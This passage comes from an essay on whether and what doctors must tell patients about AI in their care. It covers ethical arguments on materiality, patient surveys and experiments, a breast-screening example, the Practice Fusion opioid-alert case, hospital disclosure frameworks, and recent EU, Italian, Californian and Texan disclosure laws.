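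This answer doesn't fully defeat the comparison, because doctors also ask colleagues about particular patients without always reporting the conversation. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, borrows an example from Cohen in which a junior doctor follows a senior's advice without fully understanding it, but still acts in her patient's interest if she has good grounds for trusting his judgment over her own. The comparison with AI holds as long as the clinician has such grounds for trusting the system and still makes the decision herself. It fails if she accepts whatever the system recommends, because the system is then no longer one input among many.

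Hatherley would reply that such a doctor acts wrongly by misusing the system, not by staying silent. But a doctor can commit both wrongs at once, as the surgeon in Johnson v. Kokemoor arguably did. A patient needs to know that his doctor simply adopts the computer's answer before he can do much about it, such as seeking a second opinion.

Hatherley also objects to deriving a duty to disclose from patients' behaviour. He imagines a homophobic society in which many patients would refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay. Under Findley and colleagues' definition, the doctor's sexuality would be material, and he would have to disclose it. Nobody should accept that result, so a change in consent rates does not by itself make a fact material.

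The example is a sound objection to the definition but a weaker one to the experiments. Spece and colleagues offered their experiments as evidence for courts and policymakers, who would still have to judge what a reasonable patient would care about. Cohen likewise thinks that moving from data about actual people to a view about reasonable ones requires a moral judgment. A court could take the figures seriously while refusing to count prejudice. The comparison between a doctor's sexuality and a doctor's software is also weak, because the quality of the software, unlike the doctor's sexuality, affects the care, and the hospital has no claim to privacy comparable to the doctor's strong interest in keeping his sexuality private.

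Some of the worry remains, because singling out a fact for disclosure can make people suspicious of it. Cohen mentions American laws that impose special consent requirements on abortion, often to dissuade women from having one. He also sees a circularity in measuring what patients think of AI, because how much AI matters to them depends on how common they believe it is, which depends partly on whether doctors have to mention it. Experiments in 2020 and 2030 could therefore produce different results for the same software.

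Hatherley next objects that psychologists have observed algorithm aversion in people who use algorithms themselves, but not in people dealing with someone else who uses one. A forecaster's distrust of a model after seeing it make a mistake tells us little about how a patient would react to a doctor consulting one. This was a fair criticism in 2024. Cohen had found only one survey that came near the question, and it was about surgical robots rather than systems that advise doctors. The polling company YouGov asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot perform minor surgery if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. The share who said they would ranged from 36% in the UK to 73% in Nigeria.

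But a lack of evidence is no reason to think that patients don't care, and the prediction of Findley and colleagues remains open. Researchers can test it by giving patients the same recommendation with and without a mention of AI. Studies of trust have since begun to examine how people react to professionals who disclose that they use AI.

His last objection is that a reasonable patient would not be averse to algorithms. The legal test and most ethical accounts of materiality refer to a reasonable patient, and algorithm aversion is, strictly speaking, an irrational bias. So even if many patients refused treatment after learning that AI was involved, their refusals would not make the use of AI material.

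Calling this aversion irrational depends partly on the patient knowing that the algorithm is better. The man with prostate cancer doesn't know how accurate the system is, either in general or for men like him. Wariness is a sensible response to that uncertainty, and some patients have particular reasons for it. In *Race in the Machine*, Bridges (2024) argues that medical AI probably encodes the unequal care that people of colour have received for centuries, and that consent procedures should change to reflect this. Cohen and Hatherley both cite the best-known example. American hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra help, and it estimated how ill they were from how much their care would cost. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm underestimated their needs. A Black patient who wanted to know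 whether such a system had assessed him would not be biased against algorithms.

Hatherley also holds the reasonable patient to a higher standard than the law does. Neither limb of the *Montgomery* test requires patients to set their priorities as a good statistician would, and the second limb protects even eccentric priorities.

Pruski replied to Hatherley in *Materiality and practicality* (2024). He agrees that clinicians should not have to disclose AI upfront in every case, but he criticizes Hatherley's answers to the materiality argument. In his earlier paper, he imagines patients who refuse AI because they fear becoming like the cyborgs in *Star Trek*, or because they worry that it will put people out of work. He doubts that a reasonable person would treat either as a material risk, but thinks doctors must respect the refusals. He also believes that clinicians must answer truthfully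 when patients ask about AI.

Pruski's own test for materiality is stricter than that of Findley and colleagues. He argues that *Montgomery* concerns risks, so the use of AI is not material in itself, but any extra risk it brings is. If a robot operates as safely as a surgeon, a patient's dislike of robots does not, in his view, make the operation a different treatment. Patients consent to blood tests without asking whether a machine or a person analyses the sample, because they trust the laboratory's accreditation, and Pruski expects them eventually to regard AI in the same way. If care with AI became safer than care without it, doctors would have more reason to warn patients about care without it.

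Even so, Pruski thinks it prudent for now to tell patients upfront when AI plays a substantial part in diagnosis or treatment, because AI was still rare in healthcare when he wrote and patients would not think to ask. It has since become more common, but many patients still don't know whether their doctors use it, so they are hardly better placed to ask.

### Risk, rights and autonomy

The argument from risk is that AI exposes patients to dangers they should be able to refuse. Hatherley considers three. Attackers could feed a system manipulated data, but he thinks they would be more interested in defrauding insurers than in hurting patients, and he cites a study in which simple detectors caught such data very reliably. Systems may perform poorly in a new hospital, in which case he says the hospital should restrict them or wait to use them until they work. Systems may also be biased, but he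 points out that doctors are too, and nobody expects them to warn patients about their own prejudices. In general, he holds that a risk is either too small to need disclosing or large enough that someone should deal with it before the system reaches patients.

This leaves out the risks that informed consent mostly deals with. The 1% risk of paralysis did not justify banning Canterbury's operation but was still large enough to mention. AI systems can likewise be useful enough to keep and wrong often enough to matter. Hatherley's comparison with biased doctors is harder to answer. A patient who hears about the software's error rate but not the doctor's may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the doctor alone would be safer.

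The argument from rights starts from a right to refuse AI, which the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended in 2020. The weak form is a right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning by AI alone. The strong form covers any diagnosis or planning that involves AI, and only this version would require doctors to disclose decision support. Ploug and Holm derive it from a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational if the patient can give a consistent account of how society might end up in a bad state, and that account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. For example, a patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis.

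Hatherley finds this right to refuse AI far too broad. People have had rational concerns for decades about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but they have no general right to refuse it. Hospitals would also have to keep a second set of scanners and heart monitors without AI, at the expense of other patients. Ploug and Holm allow that patients might have only a right to less AI involvement where avoiding it altogether is impractical. Hatherley takes this concession as a sign that the rationale for the right is weak.

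Both points weigh against a right to refuse, but patients can be owed notice without having that right. Managed care is an example. The American Medical Association adopted an ethical opinion requiring doctors to disclose financial incentives that may limit the care they offer, although patients often cannot escape those incentives. Patients may have good reason to know about an arrangement they cannot opt out of, because they can still question the advice that results from it.

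One argument for disclosure is that AI systems threaten autonomy by bringing in values the patient may not share. Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that the threat is negligible as long as the doctor knows what the system favours and discusses the options properly. He also argues that disclosure would not help doctors explain an opaque system's reasoning, since they could still only tell the patient what the AI had said.

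He is right that the words "I used AI" would not tell a cancer patient much about whose priorities shaped the advice. But his answer requires the doctor to know that Watson favours longer life. For a patient who would rather have one better year than three worse ones, that fact is much more likely to affect the decision than the news that a computer was involved.

### Does wanting to know make a fact material?

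In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Yam and colleagues found that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care, while 7% thought it not too or not at all important. Respondents were also asked about six particular uses.

| Use of AI | Provider should tell patients | Provider need not |
|---|---|---|
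| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

A majority of respondents (53%) thought they had little or no say over whether providers used AI in their care. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. Only 16% believed that a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% believed that none had, and the rest were mostly unsure.

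Smaller studies, in which people can explain their views, show more disagreement. Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, overwhelmingly expected providers to always tell patients when AI is used. Participants in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, an interview study on stroke care, disagreed about whether patients should be told. One patient remarked, much as Cohen does, that nobody asks patients whether the doctor may use a computer or which literature he may read.

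In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) studied people in much the same position as the man in Cohen's example. They asked 51 men with prostate cancer in Liège, Belgium, about a system that would help decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. 45.1% would accept such tools in their own care, 45.1% were uncertain and 9.8% would not. In focus groups and interviews with 16 patients, some wanted more information so that they could stay involved in decisions, while others preferred to leave the matter to their doctors. The patients generally wanted a doctor to remain responsible, and found mistakes by AI less acceptable than mistakes by doctors.

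Clinicians tend to be less keen on disclosure, judging by *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Patient advocates and ethicists generally favoured notice, while doctors worried that it would overwhelm patients and add to their own workload. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for the type of suture they use. Some participants suggested telling patients about AI without letting them opt out. Only two of the 19 were patient advocates, so the study is better evidence of the arguments people make than of how many patients hold each view.

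The Pew survey asked what providers should tell people, not what would affect people's decisions. Hardly anyone would refuse an operation because software had booked the appointment, yet 56% wanted to know about AI in scheduling. They may see disclosure as a courtesy, or want to keep track of how far AI has spread. Pruski cites an English judge's observation that a doctor who communicates badly risks losing the patient's trust, which is a reason for openness even when the fact would not affect the patient's choice. Still, more people want to know about AI in diagnosis than in scheduling, as one would expect if they care more when AI could affect their treatment.

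A patient's lack of interest in being told about AI use is also a poor guide to whether it is material. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want providers to tell them about AI in scans, diagnosis and lab results. If Bridges is right about what medical AI inherits, some of the people with the strongest reasons to know are less likely to want to be told.

Some patients would rather not know whether AI is involved in their care. Pruski imagines one who realises that her dislike of AI is partly irrational and would prefer to benefit from it without thinking about it. Unless she has already said so, her doctor can't find out that she wants to avoid the subject without raising it. A general notice that AI may be used, with an offer to discuss it, would largely solve this problem for patients who don't want to know more.

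In his reply to Hatherley, Pruski suggests that public opinion might justify mandatory disclosure even if the ethical arguments fail, because in a democracy it may be enough that most people want it. This is an argument for a statute, and it doesn't show that AI is material to any particular patient's decision. It also needs a limit, since the majority in Hatherley's homophobic society could vote to make gay doctors identify themselves. A law requiring hospitals to tell patients about their software doesn't wrong anyone in that way, so the main objections to it concern its cost and whether the notice would be useful to patients.

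## Which facts about an AI system's role do people need?

A woman invited for breast screening might go to another clinic if she is told that the software misses more cancers in women like her. Telling people only that a clinic uses AI gives them little to act on.

Several authors have listed what a notice should contain. Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, set out to write a checklist only for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* takes the *Montgomery* ruling to cover an AI tool's function, accuracy, degree of autonomy and known limits. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* adds whether patient information leaves the hospital and how far a human reviews the output. There are eight main candidates for disclosure, leaving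 aside the handling of personal data, which raises separate questions of permission.

| Fact | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|
| The organisation uses AI | Ask about it, and know where to report a mistake |
| What the system does | Supply information the system lacks |
| How much its output weighed in this case | Ask for the other reasons, or seek a second opinion |
| How it performs against the human alternative | Choose the more accurate of the two |
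| How it performs for people like them | Notice that the average figure doesn't apply to them |
| Whether anyone really checks the output | Decide how carefully to check it themselves |
| Whose interests or instructions shape it | Discount the advice, and ask about options it plays down |
| What choices they have | Opt out, or ask for a person |

### Use, function and weight

Some patients find it useful to know simply that a clinic uses AI. A participant in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a study of AI in heart care, wanted to know about device monitoring because "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact". But a prostate cancer patient interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues wanted to know that the opinion was the doctor's own but that AI had influenced it. He was asking how much weight the software's output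 carried, which "we use AI" would not have told him.

People who know what information a system uses can supply information it lacks. In her slides on AI liability, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello describes a hypothetical patient, Mr Park (*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*). His hospital's software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if it estimates the risk of sepsis at 25% or more. Mr Park has just had surgery, and some of his vital signs are unusual even when he is well. The software sends no alert, the nurse notices too late, and he dies. A relative who knew that the software used only his record could have told the nurse about any symptoms missing from it, such as confusion.

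The nurse needed information about the software more than the family did. Mello advises hospitals to ask developers how closely the training population resembled their own patients and what the tool did badly in testing. A nurse or doctor cannot tell patients or their families about a weakness the developer never mentioned to the hospital.

How much the system's output influenced a decision is harder to describe, because it varies from patient to patient. Di Palma and colleagues think the doctor should explain what the system added, whether it changed her proposal, which of its limitations matter in this case and how a professional reviewed the result. Stein and colleagues also think patients should know that AI is involved, but they don't think patients need to hear that the doctor overruled it, because patients expect her to settle conflicts between sources, as she does when a scan and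 a blood test support different conclusions.

Suppose the system in Cohen's prostate cancer example had favoured monitoring the tumour, and the doctor still recommended surgery. If she overruled it because the system works badly for men with his type of tumour, the patient learns very little from the disagreement. If she thought the choice was close, he needs to know that, and the system's output is one of her reasons for thinking so. Stein and colleagues are right that a doctor needn't report every disagreement, but one that reflects real doubt between two reasonable options is worth reporting.

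### An invented screening example

Suppose that 8 of every 1,000 women who attend a breast screening programme have cancer. Some clinics use AI-assisted reading and others use only human readers. Both methods find 6 of the 8 cancers and cause the same number of false alarms. Women from one group made up very little of the software's training data. Their cancer rate is the same, but AI-assisted reading finds only 4 of every 8 cancers in this group, while human readers still find 6.

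| Per 1,000 women screened | Cancers present | Found with AI assistance | Found by humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Women in the subgroup | 8 | 4 | 6 |

A woman who is told only that her clinic uses AI has no good reason to go elsewhere. Switching to a human-only clinic because she dislikes computers may make her feel better, but on average it doesn't change her chance of having a cancer found. Women in the subgroup do have a reason to switch, but they can't learn it from this notice.

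The subgroup figure does reveal it. For these women, switching to human readers finds 2 more cancers per 1,000, so each woman has a 1 in 500 chance that the switch will catch a cancer the software-assisted reading would miss. That is 28 times the 1 in 14,000 risk that Whitaker's surgeon should have mentioned. The harm is different, but a woman who can avoid it by going to another clinic would very likely give the risk weight.

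Now suppose every clinic uses the software. A woman in the subgroup can choose only between AI-assisted reading, which still finds half the cancers, and no screening. Neither the notice nor the subgroup figure changes her sensible choice, which is to attend. The figure matters a great deal to the people who run the programme, because they could send these women's scans to human readers. She might also need it later to complain about a missed cancer.

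An accurate overall figure can hide a lower detection rate in one subgroup of women. If the software finds 4 cancers per 1,000 women in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients, it needs to find only about 6.2 per 1,000 among the others for the average to be 6. A randomised trial would need about 19,500 women from the subgroup in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4 and 6 per 1,000. Most clinics will have far less data than that, so they can honestly say only that nobody knows how well the software works for these women. That uncertainty is worth disclosing too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* includes uncertainties that a reasonable patient would think important among the things to disclose.

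A figure for the software alone would mislead people in another way. A woman told that it misses a quarter of cancers would probably be alarmed if she didn't know that human readers miss a quarter as well. Giving both figures partly answers Hatherley's complaint that patients hear about the faults of software but not about those of doctors.

### Whether anyone really checks

"A doctor reviews every result" may mean that a radiologist studied the scan and reached her own view before she saw what the software had found, or that she clicked "accept" on the software's finding without studying the scan. The patient can rely on the doctor's judgement in the first case, but should read the result carefully and ask questions in the second.

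Asking an AI model to check its own answer can make the answer worse. Di Palma and colleagues describe an evaluation of ten large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on written medical cases. When evaluators asked "Are you sure?" without giving any new information, the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. A doctor who checks an AI diagnosis by asking the model again has not reviewed it, because a review requires comparing the diagnosis with the examination, the test results or some other outside evidence.

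Hospitals could test whether clinicians really review the software's output by planting known errors and counting how many the clinicians catch. This would be a better test than publishing how often clinicians overrule the software, because a low rate could mean either that the software is usually right or that nobody is looking. Patients would not need the details, but they would learn much more from "our staff catch nine in ten of the errors we plant" than from "a human is in the loop".

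### Who paid for the advice

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic health record software. It earned money partly by creating alerts that drug companies paid for, and it said about 30,000 practices used its platform (Los Angeles Times, *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020). In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking a kickback of nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer, whose marketing department paid for an alert about pain and helped design it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*). *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) identifies the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma.

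The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, traces the deal through the company's emails. In 2013 Practice Fusion and Purdue discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped it in favour of an alert that would increase sales. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public alarm about opioids. Practice Fusion proposed to aim the alert at patients who had never taken opioids and at those taking immediate-release ones, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release products but also less profitable for the company. Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

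The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and listed possible treatments. Prictor notes that it presented opioids as comparable to treatments backed by good evidence, such as exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and other painkillers. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019 and led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

The most useful fact for these patients was that a company selling one of the listed treatments had paid for the list. Patients who knew that could have asked why their doctor was suggesting an opioid before exercise or ordinary painkillers, and doctors who knew could have asked themselves the same question. Most of the other facts in the table would have helped these patients little. A notice that software had reminded the doctor to ask about pain would have been true and reassuring. There was also human review, since a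 doctor wrote every prescription.

The doctors don't seem to have known about the payment. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories* observes that clinicians are often unaware of conflicts of interest in the alerts they receive. Moore's doctor in California could have disclosed his own research plans, but a doctor using Practice Fusion had no interest of her own to declare, so only the two companies could have disclosed the payment. Prictor suggests that the Australian drug industry, which already publishes its payments to doctors, should also publish its payments to software vendors. The American settlement went further and required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. Independent approval is the better remedy for a kickback, because patients who are warned about corrupt advice still receive it.

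Disclosure is better suited to lawful interests, such as a hospital's wish to save money, because nobody is going to ban them. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a system instructed to take an insurer's perspective may favour a different outcome from one instructed to take the patient's, even when the clinical facts are identical. For the campaign chatbot, the equivalent instruction is the goal its operators have given it.

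### Ask, tell or neither

Hospitals can't discuss eight facts about every program they run, so they need a way to decide what to disclose. Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed one in *JAMA* in 2025. A hospital considers the risk of physical harm and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, by opting out of the tool or behaving differently in a way that serves their interests.

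| | Patient can act on the news | Patient can't act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk of physical harm** | Ask for consent | Tell |
| **Low risk of physical harm** | Tell | Neither |

The relevant risk is the one that remains after humans have had a chance to catch the error. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on the framework, quotes the question as whether "the human in the loop will successfully detect errors". A hospital therefore has to consider how often the tool errs, how many of its errors the staff miss, and how badly those errors could hurt someone.

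This makes the sepsis model hard to classify. A missed case can kill, but patients usually can't opt out, and most can do little with the knowledge that the model is in use. If nurses still assess every patient themselves, the remaining risk may be low, and the hospital doesn't need to tell patients or ask for their consent. If nurses have come to rely on the alerts, the risk is high and the hospital should tell patients. So two hospitals using the same software could have different duties to disclose it, depending on how much their nurses rely on it.

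In breast screening, what women need to know depends on how the programme uses the software. If it replaces a human reader and may miss cancers, the clinic should ask for consent when women can choose human-only reading, and otherwise tell them about the software. If it only adds a check after the radiologists have read the scan, the case for asking for consent is weaker, because the software is more likely to cause needless follow-up tests than missed cancers.

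AI-drafted replies from a doctor fall into the "tell" category. Physical harm is unlikely if the doctor reads the draft properly, but Mello, Char and Xu think that a patient who knows about the AI "may be more likely to question something that seems odd". They make a similar argument for nursing summaries written by AI. A daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's summary might look it up, spot an omission and alert the next nurse.

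The commentary objects that Mello, Char and Xu also argue against broad disclosure because patients in hospital already have too much information to absorb. It questions whether overwhelmed people can act as quality inspectors. This objection is stronger for the nursing summary than for the email. The daughter may know that her mother fell yesterday, but she can't be expected to know what a complete nursing note contains. A patient reading an emailed reply about her own rash knows whether she told the doctor it was on her left arm.

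The commentary's criticism of the "neither" category is more damaging. Mello, Char and Xu rely on staff to catch errors, yet they concede that staff may miss them because of overwork, unfamiliarity with a tool's weaknesses or automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Few hospitals can measure how often staff miss errors. In a 2025 survey that the commentary cites, 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and only a little over half had a formal approval process for AI. An organisation that doesn't know its error rate may well choose the category that requires no work. One simple correction would be to let hospitals use "neither" only for tools whose remaining risk they have measured, and to make "tell" the default for the rest. The commentary's preferred solution is independent intermediaries who would assess systems on patients'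 behalf, though it accepts that nobody has yet built them for healthcare.

For tools that call for disclosure, Mello lists six things to tell patients:

1. The organisation is using an AI tool.
2. What the tool does.
3. The basics of how it works, including the clinician's role.
4. Why the organisation believes it improves care.
5. The basics of how the organisation monitors its performance, including in subgroups.
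6. Any choices the patient has about its use.

This covers most of the eight candidates but leaves out how much the output counted in the particular case and whose interests shaped it. A clinic using Practice Fusion could have honestly addressed all six points without mentioning Purdue. The fifth point also doesn't give the woman in the screening example what she needs, because a clinic can truthfully say that it monitors performance in subgroups without telling her that the software finds 4 cancers where human readers find 6.

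Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, sort tools into the same three categories by different criteria: how autonomous the model is, how far it departs from standard practice, whether it deals directly with patients, how much clinical risk it introduces, and how much administrative work notification or consent would create. They also provide a scoring system, according to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024). Rose told reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that patients should give formal consent when a tool makes decisions on its own or would significantly change their treatment plan, and that hospitals may not need to notify patients if their care doesn't change.

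Rose and Shapiro's attention to departures from standard practice is useful because patients assume that a clinic does things in the usual way and have no reason to ask unless told otherwise. But none of the five criteria concerns what patients can do with the information. In the screening programme with no human-only reading, a high score on the criteria could lead the clinic to ask for consent that women can refuse only by giving up screening. The administrative criterion has a similar weakness, because the burden of telling patients something doesn't make it less important to them. Rose defends this criterion by arguing that long consent procedures can interfere with care and leave patients confused and anxious, which is a good reason to keep the conversation short.

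### What wins people over

Two experiments have measured which facts make people more willing to accept medical AI. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues asked 340 American adults to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch and app that use AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each participant saw 16 pairs of labels for such devices and chose the device in each pair that they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight elements, and the table shows how much each element raised the chance that participants would choose a device, in percentage points.

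| Element on the label | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions that a healthcare provider verifies results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions improvement over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, rather than unless they opt out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions expert endorsement | +7.3 | +9.0 |
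| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The safety checks had no statistically significant effect. Participants also said the labels were easy to read, though 78% of them had at least a bachelor's degree.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined visiting a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph, and chose one visit from each of six pairs. It was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random to estimate the influence of each. Participants were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the software outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. Over the same baseline, matching a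 specialist added 24.8 points and matching a general practitioner added 19.1. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, training on data representative of the US population added 11.9, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration or certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital, added 11.1 each. Certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

Both experiments measure which facts make AI more acceptable, but those facts don't necessarily help people choose well. Zhu and colleagues also had participants rate labels one at a time, and found that mentioning regulatory approval cut the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%, while mentioning a provider's oversight cut them by 25%. Fewer second opinions are good for patients if the device works and the oversight is real, but if the doctor barely glances at the results, the same labels discourage people from getting a check they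 need. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers on the rash experiment, warns that hospitals shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time, training or skill to oversee AI for each patient (University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*).

Accuracy is the clearest example of a fact that is both persuasive and useful. But the people with the most to gain from clear information may benefit less from it. In the smartwatch experiment, high accuracy raised acceptance by 21.4 points among participants with high health literacy, but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy.

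Facts can also be useful without persuading anyone. External validation means testing a device on people other than those whose data its developers worked with, which helps show whether it will work for someone new. Yet it was among the least influential elements on the smartwatch label. In the rash experiment, some visits came with the warning that the developers had trained the software on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. Participants were no less likely to choose these visits than visits with no information about the data. They may have assumed the worst when they heard nothing, or missed what the warning implied. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out in the average, since 62% of participants were White. A hospital that chose its disclosures by their effect on acceptance would have no reason to include the warning. But a Black patient with a rash could use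 the warning to ask for a dermatologist, and Bracic and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy of such diagnoses varies with skin tone.

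## What must patients and chatbot users be told by law?

A hospital that chooses its own disclosures can leave out whatever might put patients off. Since the start of 2025, a handful of laws have limited that choice. Each requires disclosure of a particular fact about AI, and so treats that fact as material. The EU's AI Act and a California law on companion chatbots require that people be told they are talking to a machine. Italy and Texas require that patients be told AI is used in their care. Another California law requires that patients be told when no clinician has read a message that AI wrote.

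### Talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied to AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people learn clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A hospital that only uses another company's chatbot has no duty under Article 50(1).

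Disclosure is meant to help people judge what the system tells them and avoid relying on it too much, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, which don't bind the courts, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling a chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with an AI companion to which the user may grow attached. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

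Under Article 50(1), providers need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This test resembles the reasonable patient test in the medical case *Montgomery*, which is used to decide which facts matter. In Article 50(1), the legislature has already decided that the use of AI matters, so the test is only whether people would know about it without being told.

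The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the system is AI, and it isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots. Providers can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and some users, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, would find its nature less obvious. A coding assistant available only to professional developers therefore qualifies, while a helpdesk chatbot does not. The Commission also exempts interactive systems that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. The doctor knows she is using software, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether her patient knows.

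California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers a much smaller group of systems. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and excludes bots used only for customer service, among others. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. If some people would guess that they were talking to AI and others wouldn't, a European provider has to give notice, but a Californian operator can argue that a reasonable person would not be misled.

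SB 243 drops this test for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must always tell them that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a risk warning. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

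In addition to requiring disclosure, California bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. A user may know that the chatbot is a machine and still be at risk from what it says.

### AI in the consulting room

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. The right is set out in a single sentence, Article 7(3) of the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The article doesn't specify who must inform the patient, when, or in how much detail, and it contains no exemptions. The Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a print that sets the two chambers' versions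 side by side, shows that the Chamber of Deputies amended several other articles in June 2025 but did not change this one.

On its wording, then, the right covers even the low-risk tools that Mello, Char and Xu would let hospitals leave unmentioned.

Article 13 of the Italian Parliament's law requires more of people in the "intellectual professions", which in Italian law include doctors, lawyers and accountants. To preserve clients' trust, they must tell them about the AI systems they use in language that is clear, simple and exhaustive. These requirements can conflict, since an exhaustive explanation from a doctor would include the system's known weaknesses, while a simple one might be only a sentence long.

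It is also unclear how far Article 7(3) reaches, because under Article 3(5) the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. A broad reading of Article 3(5) would leave little of the patient's right, since Article 50(1) of the AI Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients about software they consult. The more natural reading is that Article 3(5) protects the companies that make AI systems, while Article 7(3) binds the people who treat patients. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the courts may have to decide.

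Texas has two laws, both now in effect according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, published by the malpractice insurer TMLT. SB 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, requires health care practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose that use to their patients. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, diagnostic purposes include recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's record. The disclosure clause prescribes no wording or deadline.

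The man with prostate cancer in Cohen's example would therefore learn in Texas that AI had contributed to his doctor's advice, though she still doesn't have to mention the journal articles that influenced her. Cohen doubted that courts would require this disclosure, but Texas legislators have, regardless of how much the software influenced the advice or whether a reasonable patient would care.

According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, the second law, HB 149, applies when a patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system" in the course of care. The provider must tell the patient in writing by the date of the service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Texas thus treats both a patient's interaction with AI and the clinical use of AI as material. The penalties are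 heavy on paper. A violation of SB 1188 carries a penalty of $5,000 to $250,000, depending on intent and on whether the violator used health information for financial gain, and a practitioner can lose her licence.

### Messages nobody has read

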